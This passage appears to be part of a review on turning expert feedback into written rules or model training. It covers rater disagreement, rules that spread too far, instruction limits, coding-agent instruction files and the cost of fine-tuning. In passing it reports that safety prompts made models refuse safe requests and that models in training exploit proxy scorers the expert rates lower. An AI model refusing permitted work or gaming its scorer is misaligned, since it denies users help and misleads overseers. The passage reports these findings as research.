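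Mental health experts can disagree much more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 answers from four models on eight factors. The reliability of their scores, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 means perfect agreement), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged and the third stressed cultural context. If one gives an answer 5 and another gives it 1, the average of 3 represents neither view. The study had only three raters, but they had the same instructions and similar training, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.

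Raters agree more on narrow, concrete questions. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters applied clinician-led rules to 94 chatbot conversations. They agreed in 93 cases on whether the chatbot had respected limits on medication advice, but in only 76 on whether it had referred the user when it should have. However, few conversations tested the medication rule. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), agreement between coders was 0.84 on whether an answer advised against a treatment, but 0.61 when they had to choose among four positions. A narrower question also hides some disagreement, because if one coder labels an answer "neutral" and another labels it "recommended", they still count as agreeing that it did not advise against the treatment.

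Discussion can also help experts resolve disagreements. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored AI safety research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the text. Estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards, though the second figure counts only revised judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. The estimate rose to 77% when only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points were kept, but those 92 comparisons were chosen for their clarity, so agreement on ordinary cases would be lower. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time.

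Commenting on *TASTE*, a user of the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. Clinicians correcting a chatbot between appointments would have the same problem.

When experts still disagree after discussion, a service can follow the majority, keep separate rules for each expert or have the model abstain. Majority rule suits questions of fact. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Majority rule suits Jafari's psychiatrists less well, because replacing one of them could reverse the rule. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on teenagers' mental health, followed the view shared by at least two of three clinicians, who still disagreed after two rounds of practice. Having models debate the question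 is no substitute for discussion between the experts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), simulated debates that started from two experts' conflicting labels reached the experts' own later consensus only about half the time.

Separate rules for each expert work when experts use the model in their own practice and take responsibility for the result. They are hard to defend in a public chatbot, where two people in the same danger could get different answers because different therapists wrote the rules.

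When a model abstains, it leaves the disputed question to a person. Jafari and colleagues warn that an outright refusal can feel dismissive, and in a crisis can leave someone without essential help. The model should therefore leave out only the disputed advice and still give emergency contacts. To abstain at the right time, it also has to recognise a disputed case. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as an answer's length and the criterion's wording, but did only slightly better than chance. A service can more easily list the topics on which its own experts have already disagreed.

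### A rule that spreads too far

Overgeneralisation occurs when a model applies feedback in situations it was not meant for. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that follows this too broadly will also drop emojis from a birthday message to a friend.

They tested 100 such pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They wrote half of the feedback themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The simplest method put the feedback in the prompt and told the model to apply it only where relevant. Because the feedback was in every prompt, the model had to judge its relevance each time, and it was often wrong.

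Their own method, C3PO, teaches the limits of a rule through examples:

1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the rule applies, such as an email asking the boss for a day off.
2. It also writes "near-scope" requests, which look similar but fall outside the rule, such as an email to a friend. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
3. The model answers all of them without the feedback, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the rule.
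4. Fine-tuning makes the revised answers more likely where the rule applies and trains the model to keep its original answers everywhere else.

The training minimises the sum

L = L(apply the rule) + λ₁ L(keep unrelated answers) + λ₂ L(keep near-scope answers)

where each L on the right is a penalty for failing at that aim, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two. The scores below compare each method's answers with the original model's. GPT-4 did most of the scoring, and simple programs checked rules on matters such as length.

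| Method | Following the rule where it applies (higher is better) | Change where it does not apply (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training only on cases where the rule applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Asking the model to reason about relevance halved the unwanted changes, but the model also followed the rule less where it applied. C3PO reduced adherence there much less. Stephan and colleagues put its reduction in overgeneralisation at 30%, though these averages show a larger fall, from 0.50 to 0.15. Training without the out-of-scope examples caused as much unwanted change as the prompt did, so those examples seem essential.

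C3PO changes the model's weights, so a hospital that rents its model may be unable to use this method. But the hospital can still test a written rule on near-scope cases, such as a question about how to store a drug that the kidneys clear.

Mistral 7B is far weaker than today's models, but studies of newer systems found related mistakes. As TellOnce's memory grew, a larger share of the rules it selected did not apply to the task. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts that made current models refuse more unsafe requests also made them refuse more safe ones. Neither study repeated the emoji test, so they don't show how often a current model would apply a single, clearly limited instruction too widely.

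### Too many rules at once

An expert who keeps correcting a model will keep adding rules, and each new rule makes it harder for the model to follow them all. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and checked the results with a program. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed every rule in at least half its answers until the number of rules reached seven. For 12 of the 15 models, the limit was three rules or fewer.

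Failures on different rules were almost independent, so the chance of breaking at least one grows with each rule added. To follow thirty rules at once in 90% of answers, a model would have to follow each one 99.65% of the time. Asking the model to plan its answer first made no difference. Letting it correct itself, or make up to five attempts, increased the number of rules it could follow by only one or two.

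*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested larger numbers of easier rules, most of which required or banned a particular word in a short essay. A program again checked the essays.

| Share of answers that followed every rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
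| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |

These models followed ten rules better than Vasileva's followed seven, probably because the rules were easier, so there is no single limit on how many rules a model can follow. Perfect answers became rarer as rules were added, partly because there were more rules to break and partly because the models followed each rule less reliably. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with ten, about 77% of its answers would have been perfect (0.938⁴ ≈ 0.77, using the unrounded 93.8%), rather than 24%. Presenting the rules as a list, a table or prose made little difference, except that Gemini did much worse with tables and prose.

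An answer that misses one rule out of 80 may still be a good one, and partial compliance falls more slowly than full compliance. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier studies. In one, the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 instructions to include particular words. In another, a model judged that 65.7% of answers followed all ten of their instructions, but a program found that only 21.3% did. An expert who relies on a model to check a long list of rules may therefore get a much too favourable result.

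### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Software developers have probably gone furthest in collecting written rules. Many projects have an instruction file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. With the developers' files, success rose by 2.4% on average, which chance could explain (p = 0.21). With files written by a model, success fell by 2%, which chance could also explain. The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more, and costs rose by over 20%.

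Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two agents on up to 17 tasks each, with three attempts per task and condition. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study is small and would probably have missed a moderate effect. But Khatri examined near misses and found that the agents had failed because of faulty design or programming, not because they lacked information the file could have supplied.

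One instruction that did seem useful was a warning in a project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from only a few tasks, but it makes sense because the warning gave the agent a fact it could not easily have inferred.

TellOnce measured whether agents followed a user's preferences, and written rules made them do so more often. Gloaguen and Khatri measured whether the code worked, so their results don't contradict that finding. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the project's other documents don't cover. A paediatrician can apply the same principle by writing rules about her hospital's practice and about mistakes she has seen, and leaving out general medicine that the model already handles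 well.

### Resolving conflicts and pruning

A long list is also more likely to contain conflicts. Some are obvious, such as two rules that give different limits for the same dose. Others appear only in certain cases. For example, an answer can follow both "Keep answers under 50 words" and "Explain every risk of the drug" unless the drug has many risks.

One solution is to rank the rules by authority, as OpenAI's Model Spec does. Under the instructions for a judge model in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), a later instruction also replaces an earlier one that it contradicts at the same level. This makes sense when one expert has changed her mind, but when two experts of equal standing disagree, it favours whoever commented last. Software should therefore record who wrote each rule and send conflicts between different people's rules to a human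 reviewer.

Pruning can start with duplicate rules. In *ZORO* (2026), a tool for managing coding agents' rules, a user combines "Buttons should be imported from the design system" with "Avoid importing buttons from external libraries", since both require the same thing. Keeping both for emphasis may not help. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), models complied less when a rule appeared in two places than when it appeared only in the better of the two, though the effect came from a single model.

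Rules that apply only to certain tasks can move to an external memory or separate prompts. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested instructions averaging 1,723 words and found that models rarely followed very long ones perfectly. It suggests dividing the work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions. A program, rather than the model, can apply rules that need no judgement, such as a maximum dose.

Someone can check whether a remaining rule is still useful by removing it and rerunning the test cases several times. If the answers stay as good, the model probably no longer needs the rule. This works only if the tests include cases where the rule applies. A rule about a rare emergency may appear useless because no test contains that emergency, so an expert should write such a case before anyone deletes the rule.

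## When does training on the feedback work better?

Even a pruned list of rules takes up space in every conversation, and the model still has to apply each rule in the right cases. Developers can instead train the model on the experts' comments. Training replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′, so that the model answers without the comment as it would with the comment in its prompt. In the dosing case, the model's reply would include a question about the child's kidneys even with no rule in the system prompt.

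### Training on corrected answers

Imitation Learning from Language Feedback (ILF) grew out of the 2022 experiments with offensive words and Reddit summaries. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe four steps:

1. **Comment.** A person reads the model's answer and describes its most important fault.
2. **Refine.** A model writes several new answers with the comment in view.
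3. **Select.** A model judges which new answer takes the best account of the comment.
4. **Fine-tune.** Training makes that answer more likely in response to the original request, without the comment.

Hired annotators, who were not domain experts, commented on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 that follows instructions wrote five revisions of each summary and chose one. People then compared the trained models' summaries of other posts with human-written ones.

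| Model | Share preferred to a human-written summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on uncorrected summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the chosen revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |

Training on uncorrected summaries reached 27.3%, so the comments added only four points. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the difference. ILF worked better when combined with ordinary preference data. When a second model, trained on people's choices between summaries, picked the best of 64 outputs from the ILF model, people preferred the result to a human-written summary 50.8% of the time.

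The wording of the comments seems to have mattered too. In 2022, ILF beat the instruction-following model with 100 comments written by the researchers, but not with 100 from the hired annotators. Scheurer and colleagues point out that in their own comments they had often specified what the summary should include.

### Getting the first attempt right

ILF copies good revisions and learns nothing from bad ones. Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses both. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from a weakness of training over several attempts. If the reward is the total score of the first answer and the revision, a model can increase it by getting better at revising while its first answers stay as bad as before. A parent asking about a dose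 has no paediatrician at hand to criticise the first answer. RLTF therefore aims to maximise

J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

where π is the model, x the request, R(x, y) the score of answer y, and E the average over requests and answers. The critique does not appear in the formula because nobody will supply one when the model is in use.

In the version called self-distillation, the model gives a first answer y₀, reads a critique and writes a revision y₁. Training then changes the probability of y₁ as a reply to x alone, in proportion to

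A = R(x, y₁) − (mean score of the first answers)

Suppose one of four first answers is right, so their mean score is 0.25. Subtracting this mean from each revision's score gives a correct revision +0.75, which makes it more likely as a first answer, and a wrong one −0.25, which makes it less likely. If the formula subtracted the revisions' mean score instead, four correct revisions would each get zero, and the model would learn nothing when the critique had worked best.

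A second version, feedback modelling, also trains the model to predict the critique. The researchers tested both versions with Llama 3.1 8B as the learner and the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. They compared the two versions with GRPO, which learns from scores alone, and with Feedback Descent, which uses comments to improve text without changing the weights.

| Task (first attempts only) | Before training | GRPO | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
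|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about who is lying | 5.8% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Self-distillation did worse when the critique indicated only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critique contributed to the gain. Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompt optimisers learned little from the content of the feedback.

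Comments on particular steps may be especially useful. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on step-by-step critiques of its reasoning, again written by a model. The trained model scored 16.11 points higher than with GRPO and 5.27 points higher than with a reference solution in place of the critique. The critiques mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning had failed and left correct parts alone.

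### Comments as a description of the answer

A feedback-conditional policy learns from comments without turning them into scores. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, place the comment before the request during training, so that the model learns which answers attract which comments. For an answer y and a comment c, the model they aim for satisfies

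p_new(y | x, c) ∝ p_old(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

Given a comment, the model is more likely to produce an answer if the old model might have written it and a reviewer would probably have made that comment about it. In use, software adds a favourable comment such as "Accurate and clear", and the model writes an answer to match. In a later stage, the model writes answers to match favourable comments, receives new comments on those answers and trains on the new comments.

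With GPT-5-nano as the reviewer, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO, using scores from the same reviewer, reached 38.4%, so training on comments worked about as well as training on scores. The method still used some scoring, because the researchers chose the first training examples by correctness and used scores to identify favourable comments.

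The model learned what the comments meant. After the first stage, its accuracy on MATH500 was 68.5% when the added comment was wholly positive and 17.1% when it was wholly negative. However, praise for brevity made training unstable, because short answers earned approving comments and training on those made the next answers shorter still. Training stabilised once the researchers removed comments about length. A clinician who often praises short answers could have a similar effect on a model that trains on her comments.

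Real users' remarks can also serve as training material. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used 14,000 conversations in which people had replied to a chatbot's answers. For each token yᵢ of an answer, they computed

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

where o is the user's next message. If someone complains "I said YES or NO only", the extra words after "YES" become less probable once the model has seen the complaint, and training discourages them. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, including a rise from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on the same test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and programming prompts. These were ordinary users, and their messages show whether an answer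 suited them better than whether it was professionally sound.

### Stretching a small number of expert judgements

Reinforcement learning can need far more judgements than experts have time to make. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used about 100,000 when they trained models directly on an expert's scores. They then tried to use fewer by adding a proxy, a weaker model that learns to score answers as the expert would. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert for short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for plans for AI safety experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5.

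A model in training eventually finds answers that the proxy overrates, so the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse, so they tried to stop training in time. When the proxy learned from comments placed in its prompt, they paused training every 50 steps and collected 100 new expert judgements. If the expert's score had dropped by at least one standard deviation since the last check, they gathered comments on the model's latest answers and rewrote the proxy's marking instructions. When they fine-tuned the proxy on the comments instead, it was robust enough that they could update it at fixed intervals.

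The table shows how much of the improvement from direct training each method achieved, and how many fewer expert judgements it needed.

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising the writing model's prompt | 0% | 25% |
| Training with an uncorrected proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Training with a proxy that had expert guidance in its prompt | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
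| Training with a proxy fine-tuned on expert comments | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

The expert's comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy that learned only from the scores failed within 200 steps after every update, whereas one that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that had both.

Even the smallest fine-tuned version used 3,000 judgements at the start and 1,500 more for each update. If a clinician needed ten minutes for each judgement, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours. The Ugandan epilepsy system MANANA, by comparison, learned its written rules from 50 patients' records. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. A human expert might be less consistent than Claude.

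### The same lesson in the prompt and in the weights

Training clearly beat text-only methods in Ye and Benton's experiments and on Song's puzzles, yet GEPA's prompts outperformed reinforcement learning on five of six tasks. The difference probably depends on what the model could already do. Llama 3.1 8B could hardly solve the puzzles, and Feedback Descent did not help it. But the same model could already write stories, and Feedback Descent scored higher than GRPO on that task. This fits the theoretical results, which suggest that prompts bring out existing skills more readily than they create new ones.

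The closest comparison puts the same text in both places. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, took a system prompt for answering medical exam questions and trained models to behave as if they had read it. Their method minimises

KL( p(y | x; θ′) ‖ p(y | x, c′; θ) )

Here c′ is the context including the system prompt, and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The model being trained answers without the system prompt, and a copy that is given the prompt provides the target probability for each token.

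| Accuracy on medical questions | No prompt | Prompt in the context | Prompt trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% |

The trained models were also trained on the benchmark's training questions, so their lead may not come entirely from the prompt. A stronger model would probably already follow the prompt better and gain less from training. An optimiser wrote the prompt, and none of these comparisons used comments from human experts.

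### What training can spoil

Experts often correct a text using information the model never had. Suppose the laboratory phones the paediatrician with test results, and she adds "kidney function normal" to a note the model drafted. Someone writing a rule from this edit could see that the model should leave a gap or ask. A model trained on the edited note may learn to write "kidney function normal" when nobody has checked.

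In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to notes that a commercial tool had drafted for 30,000 visits. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained something the tool could not have known. To test the effect of training on such edits, they had GPT-5.5 simulate edits to hospital summaries, using details from summaries that clinicians had written. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but added many unsupported statements. On a five-point accuracy scale, the score for Qwen2.5 7B's summaries fell from 3.39 to 1.94, and the score for Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 2.92 to 1.95.

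Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten admissions. In eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on the filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model in nine.

Training can also damage skills unrelated to the feedback. *MemSFT* (2026) reviews the usual precautions, which include training a small set of added weights (an adapter), mixing in general examples (replay), and blending the new weights with the old ones.

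The quality of the training data also matters. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's overall score from 4.07 to 4.27 for maternal health but lowered it from 4.25 to 4.03 for vaccination. Clinicians had curated about 32% of the maternal data and none of the vaccination data. The researchers think this contributed to the difference, though the two subjects also differ in other ways.

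### Control and cost

| | Feedback in the context | Feedback in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts as long as software loads the text | Lasts until someone changes the weights again |
| Scope | Affects conversations that load the text | Can affect every answer the model gives |
| Readability | Anyone with access can read the rule | Only tests show what the model learned |
| Reversibility | Someone deletes one rule | Someone restores the old weights, losing the other lessons too |
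| Access | The user needs only a place to add text | The developer needs the weights or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Side effects | The model may misapply rules or neglect some of them | The model may invent facts or lose other skills |
| Robustness | Long conversations and summaries can weaken a rule | The lesson survives a lost prompt, but later training can overwrite it |
| Cost | Low at first, then a little for every call | High at first, then little or nothing extra per call |

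Training can limit the scope of a lesson if the data includes cases where the lesson does not apply, as in C3PO. *Point of Order* (2025), which had models imitate speakers in civic debates, found that fine-tuned models kept their characters much better than other models when the prompt became simpler. However, even a paying customer may be unable to fine-tune the model they want. OpenAI did not allow fine-tuning of the instruction-following GPT-3 that wrote the revisions for ILF, so Scheurer and colleagues had to train the plain version.

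The running cost of instructions is easy to calculate. If they add L tokens to each of N calls and a token costs p, they cost

N × L × p

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's chatbot handles 200,000 calls a month, each call includes 1,500 tokens of rules, and a million input tokens cost $1. The rules then cost 200,000 × 1,500 × $0.000001 = $300 a month. If training costs $6,000, including tests and the experts' extra time, it pays for itself after 20 months if the trained model otherwise costs the same per call.

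Caching can change this result. A provider can store its processing of text that opens every call and charge less to reuse it. At a tenth of the normal price, the same rules would cost $30 a month, and the $6,000 spent on training would take almost 17 years to recover. A company with 20 million calls a month would recover that amount in about six days without caching and two months with it. Each change in medical guidelines could require another round of training, whereas changing a rule mainly takes the time to edit and test it.

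Computing may be a small part of the fixed cost. The clinical fine-tuning runs in *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026) took 10 to 20 minutes on four or eight specialised processors, after about an hour of preparing the data. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on annotations and human evaluation.

### Choosing a route, or using both

Written instructions work better when the model already has the skill and lacks only a rule or a local fact. They also suit feedback that is scarce or likely to change, or that others may need to trace to its author. The cancer-trial system of Roy Choudhury and colleagues, for example, turns corrections into small programs, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it without touching the rest. Facts about a particular patient belong in the context whether or not the model is trained on the feedback.

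Training becomes attractive when a model keeps failing despite a clear rule in its prompt, and when thousands of judgements or a reliable automatic score are available. The desired behaviour should also be stable and apply to nearly everything the model does. The case for training is stronger when the model is called very often or the prompt has no room for more rules.

Developers can combine the two. In Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues' *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), GEPA improves a set of prompts, reinforcement learning trains the model with those prompts for a few steps, and the cycle repeats. The prompts absorb much of what is specific to the task, so the weights need to change less. The combination matched the best result of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps. The researchers also fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off:

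| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | Combined with prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several documents | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The combination also preserved the model's ability to learn. A model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone learned almost nothing from further training on checking claims, while a model trained with the combined method learned the new task about as well as one with no earlier training. The feedback came from automatic scores and a model's written reflections, so it is uncertain whether experts' comments would divide as neatly between prompts and weights.

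A hospital could therefore begin with written rules and later train on the few that have proved correct and stable. It should then test the trained model with and without the old rules in its prompt. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to internalize a prompt, then gave them the same prompt again. Accuracy fell in eight of 14 combinations of model and task, and the prompt often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Penalizing the models during training for answering differently when the prompt was present reduced this harm in 12 of the 14 combinations.
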